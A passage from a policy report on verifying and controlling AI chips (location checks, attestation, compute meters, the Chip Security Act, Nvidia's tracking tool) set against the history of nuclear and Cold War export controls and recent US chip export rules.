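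The method is also imprecise. A 600 km radius around Singapore takes in most of peninsular Malaysia and part of Sumatra. That may be good enough, because the aim, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, is to find a chip's country or general region. Identifying the country would be harder near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a landmark there would need a reply in under a millisecond to rule out the Chinese side.

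Ansari cites an analysis by Brass and Aarne, who think several dozen landmarks would be enough and estimate that setting up and running the system would cost under $1 million over several years. They consider a software-only version feasible in the near future. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reportedly tracks its own AI chips in a similar way to protect them from theft.

### Ways to fool a location check

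A smuggler would not gain much by leaving an ordinary computer in Singapore to relay messages between the landmark and a chip in Hong Kong. The computer doesn't have the chip's key, so it would have to send each random number to Hong Kong and wait for the signature, which would still take at least 17 milliseconds. The relay would work only if officials accepted slow replies. For example, a limit of 40 milliseconds, chosen to avoid accusing customers with poor connections, would let a chip in Hong Kong pass.

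Adding a delay can make a chip seem further away than it is, but never closer. This matters if the only landmark is far away. A reply to Tokyo takes at least 35 milliseconds from Singapore and at least 19 from Hong Kong, so a chip in Hong Kong could appear to be in Singapore by waiting 16 milliseconds before answering. A landmark in Singapore would detect this, which is why the system needs dozens of landmarks.

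An owner might instead remove the software that answers the challenges. The chip would then stop responding, and officials would know that something was wrong but not where the chip was. It might be in China, but it might also be broken, in storage or on a network with no internet connection. Chip makers could design chips that stop working when they miss a check, although this raises the objections about remote control discussed below.

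The most serious attack is to copy the secret key from the chip. A cheap computer in Singapore could then answer every challenge correctly while the chip worked in Hong Kong. Ansari sorts possible attackers into three groups. Companies trying to avoid a rule would mostly look for software weaknesses, which existing protections can largely address. Well-funded criminal groups could attempt some physical attacks with equipment anyone can buy. A government laboratory could open up a chip and study its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips one at a time would be implausibly expensive. Ansari is more worried that a government might plant a weakness in the design or at the factory, because every chip in the production run would then have it.

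For this reason Ansari thinks the protections do not have to be unbreakable. Cheating should cost companies and criminals more than complying, and if a government tampers with its own chips, an inspector should be able to find traces of it. This is a sensible standard for a treaty with inspections, but it would do less to stop smuggling into China, where no American inspector could examine the chips afterwards.

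Even a perfect location check would not show who is using a chip remotely. A company in Shanghai could rent chips in Singapore over the internet, and the chips would pass every location test because they had never moved. Only the cloud provider could find out who was using them. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department has introduced rules on remote access, which particularly affect firms doing business in Malaysia and Singapore. A supplier would therefore have to check its customers' identities as well as its chips' locations.

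### Signed statements about a chip's work

A regulator who has located a chip might use *attestation* as one way to check what it is running. The chip produces a signed statement about its software. Nvidia burns a key into each H100 during manufacture, and the chip checks at start-up that its firmware carries a valid signature. The chip can then issue a report that software on the server's main processor verifies. Nvidia built this for cloud customers who don't want the provider to read their data.

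A safety regulator could adapt the idea so that a developer might prove, without handing over the model, that it had run a particular test and got a particular score, or that a training run had stayed below a legal threshold. But Ansari reports that the existing systems did not cover jobs spread across several chips, although Nvidia had indicated that a later generation would. The hidden training run described earlier needed about 29,000 H100s, so for now signed statements are better suited to claims about small jobs, such as the result of a test that fits on one chip.

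Similar protections on ordinary processors also have a poor security record. Researchers have repeatedly found ways into SGX, a protected area in Intel's processors. A cloud customer can often tolerate a flaw until the manufacturer fixes it, but a regulator would still have to ask whether any statement signed before the fix was true.

### Counting operations

Because legal thresholds count operations, an obvious step is to put a meter in the chip. Ansari compares three designs.

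The cheapest way to check how a chip is used would rely on counters that the H100 already contains. Engineers put them there to find faults and measure performance, and an owner can access them through the firmware. The counters could help a company keep honest records, but would offer little protection against one that wanted to cheat.

Petrie, a researcher on chip security, has proposed scattering thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block would hold an allowance that fell as the chip worked. When the allowance ran out, the block would disable the part of the chip it controlled until a regulator issued a new licence. The blocks would take up very little space:

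- Transistors in one block: about 40,000
- Transistors in 10,000 blocks: about 400 million
- Share of an H100's 80 billion transistors: about 0.5%

Ansari suspects that such a small block would not have enough room for defences against someone who measured its power use or disrupted its voltage.

A third design would seal the AI chip in a case with a separate processor that checked everything going in and out. If someone opened the case, the processor would erase its keys and could permanently disable the chip. Engineers could concentrate their defences on one case, but a single flaw might defeat all of those defences. Nobody has published a figure for how much the extra processor would slow the chip.

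A count of operations would not be enough to discover the hidden run, because the meter on one of its H100s would show the same total if the chip had spent the 100 days on climate simulations. An inspector would also have to know which chips had worked together and add up their totals without counting anything twice. The sealed processor could keep the necessary record because, unlike a plain operation counter, it would monitor the data passing between chips.

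Meters would also work poorly for small jobs. Gomes suggests that chips could log retraining and limit any job that lacked a signed statement, which might stop people from removing a model's safeguards. But the retraining experiment he cites was so small that a limit low enough to catch it would also catch students and small businesses.

### Telling training from running a model

Regulators may want to treat chips that are training a new model differently from chips that are answering users' questions. The two uses often look different from outside. In a large training run, thousands of chips work close to full power for weeks and exchange results at regular intervals, whereas the workload of chips serving the public rises and falls with demand during the day.

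The software that recognised training with 95% accuracy used signs of this kind, including power use, network traffic, and processor and memory activity. It worked on ten types of model. But that accuracy could produce many false alarms. Suppose a cloud provider runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are large training runs, and the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would flag 95 of the training runs and 495 of the other jobs, so about five out of six alarms would be false.

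A provider could reduce the number by checking only customers who rented thousands of chips. Disguised training is harder to deal with. Several sites trained the model INTELLECT-1 together and exchanged results only once every 38 minutes, so anyone looking for constant traffic between chips might have missed it. Training is also becoming harder to distinguish from serving customers. Developers now train models to reason by having them attempt huge numbers of problems and rewarding the successful answers. While a model produces those attempts, the chips do much the same work as they do for paying customers.

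### Evidence of what a developer trained

Researchers have also looked for ways to check a training run after it has finished. During training, a developer can save copies of the model at intervals and record which data it used between them. A verifier can then retrain one copy on the data recorded for the next interval and check whether the result matches the next copy. If it does, the developer probably carried out the computation it described.

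Shavit, whose proposal Ansari describes, would have each chip regularly record a digital fingerprint of the model it was working on. Inspectors would pick some chips at random and ask the developer to account for the fingerprints. They would not need to examine many. Suppose a company has declared 1 million chips and has used 29,000 of them, or 2.9%, for a secret run. The chance that a random sample of 100 includes at least one of these is:

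1 − 0.971¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The calculation works only if the secret chips are on the list inspectors choose from. A developer with 29,000 undeclared chips in another building would pass inspection, so this method needs a reliable registry and location checks.

Repeating part of a training run also requires access to the model and its data, which a company would not want to give a competitor's government. Cryptographic methods can in principle prove that a computation was correct without revealing its contents, but Shavit considers them too inefficient for training on this scale. He suggests that both sides agree on a neutral cluster they both trust and run the checks there. Nobody has yet shown that the whole procedure is secure and efficient enough.

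### How ready the technology is

Ansari reviewed 20 ways governments could use hardware to regulate AI. Seven monitor how people use computing power, six verify people's claims about that use, and seven enforce limits. The readiness ratings come from published research rather than new tests, and Ansari chose the more cautious rating when sources disagreed. Some mechanisms have more than one rating because a simple version is ready long before a secure one.

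| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud billing records, monitoring of electricity use, inspections of data centres |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks by software, chip registries, customer identity checks |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Meters on chips, evidence of training, built-in off-switches |
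| Speculative | An idea with no clear route to a product | Training runs that start only when several parties have approved them cryptographically |

Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. A national regulator can start with billing records and customer checks, because it can fine a cloud provider that lies. Rival governments would have less reason to trust each other's companies, so they would want meters and evidence of training that neither side could fake.

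Inspections are an important exception because they are ready now, and arms control already depends on them. But an inspector who counts the chips in a data centre can't tell what they computed the previous week.

The technology may also arrive too late. China is trying to end its dependence on the few companies that make advanced chips, and a meter that the US government required in Nvidia's chips would not be in Huawei's, or in chips that companies had already bought. Nvidia can, however, install location-checking software on many of those older chips.

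### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act covers where chips are, but not the harder question of how they are used. It would apply to advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, and the negotiated defence bill released in December includes it, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), its chairman, Brian Mast, says exporters need confidence that their chips will not reach the Chinese military.

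The committee's text would let the Commerce Department decide which "chip security mechanisms" to require. These could be software, firmware, hardware or physical measures. The options include inspections of the buyer's data centre, signed declarations from the company and signals that reveal a chip's location. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, points out that on-site audits would suit data centres with no internet connection.

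This flexibility weakens Neuffer's objection, because Commerce could satisfy the law without requiring anything new on a chip. It also means the Act might achieve less than its supporters hope. If Commerce wanted to avoid a fight with the industry, it could accept inspections and company declarations, neither of which would detect that a chip had been moved the next day.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, finds that the deadlines in the committee's version are much longer than those in the version lawmakers introduced in May 2025.

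| Step | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a basic mechanism | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Commerce requires reports of failed checks and tampering | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Commerce finishes studying stronger mechanisms | 1 year after enactment | 2 years after enactment |
| Commerce requires the stronger mechanisms it finds appropriate | Compulsory | Optional, within 2 years of finishing the study |

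An amendment submitted in June (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) kept the one-year deadline for basic mechanisms. If President Trump signed the Act in December 2026 with the committee's timetable, exporters might not need a basic mechanism until the end of 2027 or a stronger one until the end of 2030. The department could move faster, as Rehman urges.

Rehman, who has no legal background, also objects to the word "periodic" in the clause on audits, because an owner who knows the date of a visit can prepare for it. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can arrive at short notice. The objection is reasonable, but the word does not prevent Commerce from requiring surprise visits. A thorough audit would also be hard to fool with some warning. If inspectors asked each chip for a signed reply, an owner who had sold 500 chips could not replace them with borrowed ones. The owner would have to bring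 back the originals, which might be possible from a nearby warehouse but would be much harder from Shenzhen.

Rehman would also require Commerce to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, which the committee's text only permits. Such a record would come close to the sales registry that advocates of supplier regulation want, but it would leave out chips that never left the United States, including those of American developers and the Pentagon. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) puts the government's spending on the bill at about $12 million by 2031, not counting the industry's costs.

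### What Nvidia has said and done

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and a cosponsor of the Act, is a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips. In May 2025 he told Reuters that the technology for tracking chips was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. Independent experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed.

In November 2026 Foster described to MIT Technology Review what Nvidia had told him in private. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he said that the company's representatives "never put anything in writing", but that when technical safeguards came up, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions.

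This is one side's memory of a private conversation, and Foster wants the bill to pass. Nvidia's own products are better evidence. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that a small program on the customer's server collects data on the chips' condition and identity, and that the system estimates their location from this data and communication delays. The tool was optional at first, but on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require it for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites to check that chips are still there.

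It is therefore hard to justify calling software that estimates a chip's location "potentially infeasible". "Untested" is fairer if it means untested against people trying to cheat. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, or about one in 200 of the AI chips that Epoch AI has counted. Most of its users have presumably had no reason to cheat, since until recently they could choose not to install it. The new requirement should be a harder test, because some neoclouds may have something to hide.

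In a joint letter, CCIA and other technology trade associations asked Congress to have experts at NIST, the federal standards agency, evaluate the mechanisms before making any of them compulsory. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that working prototypes already run on H100s, and complains that the industry wants proof from a global deployment before it will allow one. The industry has a good case for independent testing, particularly by engineers who try to defeat the system. But this would not require a long delay, since NIST could do much of the work during the year that the Act allows. The sponsors do not promise perfection either, and a letter published by Senator Cotton's office concedes that "no tool is foolproof."

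### The fear of a backdoor

Many foreign customers may care more about who controls tracking than about whether it works. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a less powerful chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. A *backdoor* is a hidden way into a device that bypasses its owner's security. The regulator referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features.

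Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that they had no kill switches or spyware either, and should not have them. He argued that hackers would look for any permanent way in. He cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the American government promoted in 1993 and would have held the keys to. Researchers soon found flaws in it. Reber did not object to optional software that the owner controls, such as the feature for finding a lost phone.

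Fleet Intelligence was close to that description when customers could decline it. Nvidia now requires it of foreign neoclouds as a condition of doing business, although it is still software and the government does not impose it.

The strength of the objection depends on what the mechanism can do. A chip only has to sign a random number to answer a location check. It does not need to reveal the customer's data, and a leaked public key would not help anyone impersonate it. The customer still has to trust the software that sends the reply, but could reduce the risk of relying on it by inspecting the code and blocking any other traffic. The committee's version of the Act would require a report to the Commerce Department after a failed check, but would not require chip makers to switch the chip off.

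An off-switch is much more dangerous. Someone who stole the key for issuing licences could threaten to shut down hospitals and banks around the world, and an American president could make the same threat during a trade dispute. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he plans to introduce a bill requiring a licence to operate advanced chips. A system would verify the licence before a chip could connect. Foreign buyers might reasonably wonder whether a location check is only the first step towards such a licence. Petrie and colleagues, like Aguirre, propose that several parties share the power to approve licences, but nobody has worked out the details.

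American companies could lose sales over even a harmless mechanism if customers distrusted it. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that a government mandate would create the impression of growing American control, even though companies may have good commercial reasons to verify locations themselves. Six companies expect the opposite effect on sales. According to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, they told Congress in a letter that better verification would speed up export approvals and increase sales. The original bill, the U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), similarly argues that tracking could let the government relax some export controls.

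Both effects are plausible for different buyers. A Malaysian cloud company that has waited months for an export licence might gladly accept a location check to get its chips sooner. A foreign defence ministry would be much less willing to let an American company's software report from its computers. If it was willing to admit auditors, it could keep the machines offline and have them checked on site instead.

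## How nuclear suppliers and Cold War computer exporters were controlled

Governments have put conditions on sensitive exports since the early Cold War, and a location check would be a new condition on chip sales. Governments have coordinated these conditions through four main groups, two for nuclear goods and two for computers and other technology with military uses. All four relied on each government to license its own exporters, and none could punish a member that allowed a sale it should have blocked.

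| Group | Began | What its lists cover | Who decides on a sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | 1950 | Arms, nuclear goods and industrial technology bound for communist countries | All members together, if the goods are under embargo |
| Zangger Committee | 1971 | Nuclear material, and equipment made for nuclear use | The exporter's government |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | Much the same, plus dual-use goods since 1992 | The exporter's government |
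| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms and dual-use goods | The exporter's government |

### How a trigger list works

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, members may supply countries without nuclear weapons with nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process or produce it, only if the material comes under *safeguards*. These are the accounting and inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The treaty does not list the equipment that counts. A supplier that read the phrase broadly could lose orders to one that read it narrowly, so fifteen countries began meeting in Vienna in 1971, chaired by the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to agree on a common reading.

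The committee published its *trigger list* in 1974, so called because exporting a listed item "triggers" the demand for safeguards (Zangger Committee, 2026). Suppose a company wants to sell a reactor to a country outside the treaty. Reactors are on the list, so the company's government asks the buyer for three things: a promise not to use the material for explosives, IAEA safeguards, and the same terms on any resale. If the buyer refuses, the company gets no licence. Ordinary steel pipe is not on the list, so its buyer faces none of these conditions, even if the pipe ends up in the same building as the reactor.

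Britain worked to keep the list short, according to *Pages 22-28 from FCO 96991* (2023), an archive's summary of a 1979 Foreign Office file. The list included complete reactors and parts that an official could easily recognise, but at first it left out the pumps that circulate a reactor's coolant. A short list is easier to enforce and annoys fewer exporters, but a determined buyer can use it to work out which items to avoid ordering.

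### India's test and thirteen years without a meeting

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device developed with Canadian and American technology. Canada had supplied a research reactor without safeguards because the deal predated the IAEA. The United States responded to the test by inviting six other suppliers, including the Soviet Union, to form what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. France was the most important addition because it had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and so had stayed out of the Zangger Committee.

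The group had fifteen members by 1977 and published its guidelines the next year. In them, it asked buyers to guard nuclear material against theft and suppliers to show restraint in selling plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium. But members could not agree whether to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear sites or only on those using the imported goods. Under the weaker rule, a country could import a reactor for electricity, let inspectors visit it, and build a secret weapons plant elsewhere.

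The full group did not meet again until March 1991. Strulak (1993), who chaired the group's 1992 meeting, argues in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* that some suppliers opposed stricter conditions because of their commercial interests. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, gives a more detailed explanation based on British archives. France refused to require safeguards on all of a buyer's sites and worried that developing countries would see the suppliers as uniting against them. President Carter's officials cared most about plutonium and moved that argument to another forum. The two accounts are compatible because France, besides objecting on principle, also had reactors to sell.

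Pakistan benefited from the gap. As early as 1976, British officials knew that Pakistan might be trying to buy inverters, which control the electricity supply to a motor. Inverters are used in lifts, but high-frequency ones can also drive the centrifuges that enrich uranium. They were not on the trigger list. Britain had no meeting at which to raise the problem, so it planned to approach five governments whose companies made inverters and six more whose companies might. It was still organising these approaches in October 1978, and Pakistan had working centrifuges that year. Stewart thinks that regular meetings would probably have made the group a key forum for agreeing controls on such goods.

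### Iraq and dual-use goods

After the 1991 Gulf War, it emerged that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had been running a secret weapons programme. It had bought *dual-use* goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses, and planned to make the listed equipment itself. According to the suppliers' own history, in the IAEA's *Communication of 10 May 2005 received from the Government of Sweden* (2005), this discovery gave "major impetus" to new controls.

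In 1992 the group adopted a second list of about 65 dual-use items. A government can license these items without demanding safeguards, but it must refuse if the risk of diversion to a weapons programme is unacceptable. Members also tell one another about refusals. If Germany turns down the sale of a machine tool, for example, Switzerland has to consult Germany before approving the sale by a Swiss rival. This protects exporters from losing business to rivals whose governments are less careful.

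The same meeting settled the old dispute and required safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear sites. France was about to join the treaty, so it had less reason to resist. The group now has 48 members, according to VCDNP's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025).

### How the Khan network got round the lists

Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from a European enrichment company to Pakistan in the mid-1970s and built a network to buy parts for Pakistan's weapons programme. He later used the network to sell centrifuge technology to other countries. Iran and North Korea received designs and sample machines, and Libya ordered an entire plant of 10,000 centrifuges. Each machine has about 100 different components, so Khan's associates needed roughly a million parts for the Libyan order.

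*Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* describes how the Khan network had centrifuge equipment made for Libya. The network divided the work among half a dozen main workshops in several countries, many of which did not know what they were making. A Malaysian factory machined aluminium parts, Turkish workshops assembled motors, and a South African company built equipment to feed gas into the centrifuges. The workshops sent their products to Dubai with false papers about the final user, and the network repackaged them there for Libya.

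Malaysia was outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group and had weak export controls. But Turkey and South Africa were members, which helped the network because other members shipped goods to them with almost no checks. One careless country can therefore make a list of trusted countries unreliable.

Intelligence agencies, not licensing officers, uncovered the A.Q. Khan network. American intelligence had partly penetrated it by 2000. In October 2003, American and Italian officials diverted a German ship, the *BBC China*, to the port of Taranto and removed five containers of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023) calls this one of the most consequential seizures of its kind. But the officials missed a consignment of Turkish parts on the same ship, and Libya later handed those parts over.

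Libya gave up its programme two months after the seizure. Albright and Hinderstein estimate that it could otherwise have assembled the plant in four or five years, but it might have taken longer. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) found that Libya had received none of the rotating parts for its main order, and the South African company had tried and failed to make the steel rotors. These are the hardest components to make, and export controls helped most where Khan could not find a skilled substitute.

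The other customers, Iran and North Korea, did better. Iran has since developed at least ten centrifuge models, and an American scientist who visited a North Korean plant in 2010 saw what appeared to be about 2,000 working centrifuges. Supplier controls made both programmes slower and more expensive, but nobody can say by how many years, because both countries also had engineering problems.

In 2004 the suppliers agreed that every member should have a *catch-all* rule, which lets a government stop an unlisted item if it suspects a weapons use. This closes the gap that Pakistan and Iraq used, but only when a government is suspicious. The rule does nothing about designs, because customs officers cannot recall files that people have already copied. The IAEA found that much of the network's sensitive information, including material on weapon design, was in electronic form.

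### CoCom and the unanimity rule

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, tried to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc and China. It started in 1950 with the United States and six European allies, and Japan and most of NATO soon joined. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter of a 1979 study by the US Office of Technology Assessment, notes that CoCom had no treaty and probably no written agreement.

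CoCom kept separate lists for arms, nuclear goods and industrial goods. The industrial list caused most of the arguments, because it covered products such as computers and jet engines. Members embargoed the most sensitive goods on this list, limited the quantity of others, and only monitored how buyers used the rest. A company that wanted to sell embargoed goods had to ask its government to request an exception. Officials from every member met weekly in Paris to consider these requests, and a single objection could block one.

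Despite the veto, members approved a growing number of exceptions, whose value rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. The United States wanted the tightest embargo but made about half of the successful requests, largely because its companies led the world in computers.

Members also had to agree unanimously to take an item off the list. The National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, from the 1980s, criticises this rule because one government could keep an obsolete product under embargo, and the others might then only pretend to enforce the control. Members argued for ten years over which computers to deny the Soviet military before they agreed to lift controls on the less powerful ones. The assessment still judges CoCom "reasonably effective, albeit imperfect". It describes sales to countries outside the group as the weakest point, because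 buyers there could send the goods on to Moscow.

CoCom's effect on Soviet computing is hard to separate from the effects of central planning's failings. The Soviet bloc's ES series of computers, which copied IBM's System/360, appeared in 1972, about eight years after IBM announced the original. The embargo could account for part of that delay, but so could the Soviet decision to copy a foreign machine instead of designing a better one.

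### The Toshiba-Kongsberg case

Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, part of the Japanese electronics group Toshiba, sold a Leningrad shipyard four milling machines that could shape submarine propellers precisely. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computers that controlled them. Smoother propellers make less noise, which makes submarines harder to find. CoCom members had embargoed machines this capable, but Toshiba Machine described a simpler model in its licence application, and Japanese officials believed it.

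CoCom heard about the sale in late 1985 from a former employee of a Japanese trading company involved in the deal. When Japanese officials asked Toshiba Machine, it denied the story. The case became public only in 1987, years after the shipyard had received the machines, and Congress then banned imports from Toshiba Machine for three years. Analysts still disagree about how much damage the sale did, since Soviet submarines had started to become quieter before it.

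The fraud shows that a veto in Paris did little good when an exporter lied to its own government, because no member knew there was anything to object to. CoCom's governments responded in January 1988 by promising better enforcement. They also agreed to keep shortening the list of controlled goods and lifted controls on some slower personal computers, as the Los Angeles Times' *Allies to Tighten Export Controls* reported.

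### Supercomputers under guard

For supercomputers, officials allowed some sales but controlled how the buyer used the machine, an approach closer to what advocates now propose for AI chips. An American licence in the 1980s and 1990s could require the buyer to keep the computer in a guarded room, restrict who could log in, and record every user's work. The manufacturer might have to station its own staff beside the machine and let inspectors examine the logs and programs.

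India, for example, wanted to buy a Cray supercomputer to forecast the monsoon, but American officials feared that weapons scientists would use it as well. In 1987 they approved a less powerful model than India had asked for, with conditions on its use. India got its forecasts, and it also set up a national centre to build its own supercomputers. The centre produced its first machine in 1991.

Guards and logs were practical because supercomputers were rare, cost millions of dollars and stayed in one room. As ordinary computers improved, guarding and logging them became much less practical. Officials defined a supercomputer by its speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), with a threshold of 195 in 1991 and 1,500 by 1994. From 1996 an American company needed a licence to sell a machine above 2,000 MTOPS to a military buyer in Russia, China or India, or one above 7,000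 to a civilian buyer there. In 1999 Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, passed 2,000 MTOPS, and Apple boasted in its advertisements that the government classed it as a weapon.

By 2002 the limit for those countries was 190,000 MTOPS, 95 times the military limit of 1996. It had doubled about every 11 months. Individual processors improved more slowly, but buyers could link many cheap ones together, so a limit on single machines became less and less effective.

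Enforcement was no better than in the Toshiba case. In 1997 Russia's atomic energy minister announced that a nuclear weapons laboratory had bought computers from Silicon Graphics, an American company. The company had shipped them without a licence, and American officials learned a good deal about the sale from the minister's announcement.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom closed in March 1994 because its main target no longer existed. Its members kept their export control lists until 1996, when 33 countries, including Russia, founded the Wassenaar Arrangement to replace it. The new group does not name an enemy, and its members agree on common lists and report some of their sales and refusals to one another. Each government still decides whether to grant a licence.

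A CoCom member could stop another member's sale, but a Wassenaar member cannot. If the United States refuses to sell a machine to a buyer, another Wassenaar member may sell that buyer a similar one and tell the group afterwards. Wassenaar kept CoCom's rule that all members must agree to change the control lists, so Russia can block a new control even when the other members want it.

It's hard to say what Wassenaar has delayed, because it has no single target and its members do not publish most refusals. Its main achievement may be a shared vocabulary, which lets two governments that want to restrict the same chip-making machine describe it in the same words.

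### What carries over to AI chips

**Number of suppliers.** Chips are easier to control in this respect because fewer governments have to agree. Britain thought it might need eleven other governments to help stop the sale of inverters, but a government that wants to withhold the best chip-making machines needs to persuade only the Netherlands, where ASML is based. American law came to recognise the importance of alternative suppliers. According to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a 1988 amendment barred the United States from keeping unilateral security controls on goods that buyers could get elsewhere. The advantage with chips lasts only until the buyer can make a good enough substitute, as India did with supercomputers.

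In their civilian demand, AI chips look much more like CoCom's computers than like reactors. A country may buy a few reactors in a generation, and a power company can tolerate inspectors. Chip makers have sold millions of AI processors, mostly for ordinary business. If regulators try to control all of them, they will probably have to make many exceptions, as CoCom did, and face the same pressure from their own exporters. CoCom's experience favours controlling a short list of the best chips and removing the weakest as better ones appear.

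AI chips become obsolete much faster than centrifuges, so denying a country new chips sets it back sooner. Khan could sell Iran second-hand centrifuges from Pakistan's own programme because an old centrifuge still enriches uranium. But fast obsolescence also means regulators have to keep revising their limits, which can quickly stop making sense, as the MTOPS limit did.

Chips are probably easier to smuggle than a centrifuge plant and harder to use in secret than a set of blueprints. At around 130 kilograms each, the 3,600 servers in the hidden training run described earlier would weigh some 470 tonnes and could fit in a few dozen shipping containers. Khan's network moved its cargo in much the same way, and a smuggler could also send a few servers at a time. Once the chips are together, their electricity demand may reveal them. A large data centre could also accept the old supercomputer conditions,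 since its operator already records who uses the machines. A buyer who spread the chips over a hundred buildings would escape those conditions, much as buyers of linked desktop computers escaped the MTOPS limit.

The comparison between CoCom and AI chip controls is most doubtful on whether the suppliers share a purpose. CoCom's members quarrelled about lists but agreed that Soviet weapons threatened them. In the early years they also needed American money. In 1949 Western Europe received almost $6.3 billion in American aid, while its trade with Eastern Europe was worth about $1.8 billion. The Soviet bloc made the controls easier to maintain by cutting itself off from Western trade (Jamestown Foundation, 2023). By contrast, China, the main target of American chip controls since 2022, is one of the largest trading partners of the countries that would have to enforce them.

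The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals, but both could belong to the nuclear suppliers' group because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. A chip agreement that kept dangerous AI from third parties might attract China for a similar reason. An agreement meant to keep China behind would have to work without China's consent, as CoCom did with the Soviet Union.

The nuclear powers could also agree because the rules did not restrict their own arsenals. The guidelines of the 1970s applied only to sales to countries without nuclear weapons, and Britain explicitly aimed to keep them from affecting its status as a nuclear power. When the group drafted its dual-use controls in the early 1990s, the British defence ministry worried that other members might apply them to Britain and make it harder to buy parts for its weapons.

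## What export controls on AI chips have achieved

The United States has controlled exports of AI chips since October 2022 to keep China, and especially its armed forces, behind in AI. These rules are the only large test so far of regulating AI through suppliers. Officials have rewritten them about once a year, often because chip makers or buyers had found a way around the previous version.

### From the A100 to the H200

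The 2022 rule required a licence to sell China any chip that reached both of two limits. The first was a performance score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scored 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the limit. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips.

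A chip that reached only one limit needed no licence, so Nvidia slowed the links that connect its best chips to each other and sold these versions to China as the A800 and H800. Slower links make it harder to train one model on thousands of chips, but engineers can partly work around them. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s.

In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the link test. It set limits on the score alone and on the score per square millimetre of silicon, so that a company could not sell the same computing power as several smaller chips. It also extended the licence requirement to more than forty other countries through which chips might reach China, and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they bought the chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored just under a threshold of 2,400. The new limits did not cover memory speed,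 and the H20 reads its memory faster than the H100, which makes it good for running trained models.

| Nvidia chip | Score | Link speed (GB per second) | Memory speed (TB per second) | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Up to 2.0 | Licence needed since 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Up to 2.0 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | 3.4 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
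| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | No licence needed until April 2025 |
| H200 | About 15,800 | 900 | 4.8 | Case by case since January 2026 |

Chips could still reach China through countries that the 2023 rule left out, and Chinese companies could rent them abroad. In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration published a rule that covered almost the whole world. Eighteen close partners could have bought chips freely, while most other countries would have been limited to roughly 50,000 H100s each through 2027, with extra allowances for approved data centre operators. Exporters would also have needed a licence to send the files of the most capable closed models to many countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before most of it was due to apply. Officials said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations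 with dozens of countries.

The Trump administration tightened the rules for China and then loosened them. It told Nvidia in April 2025 that the H20 needed a licence, and in July it promised to grant one. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from selling such chips in China. Critics objected that the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the much faster H200 if the government received 25%. The rule allowing case-by-case approvals followed in January 2026.

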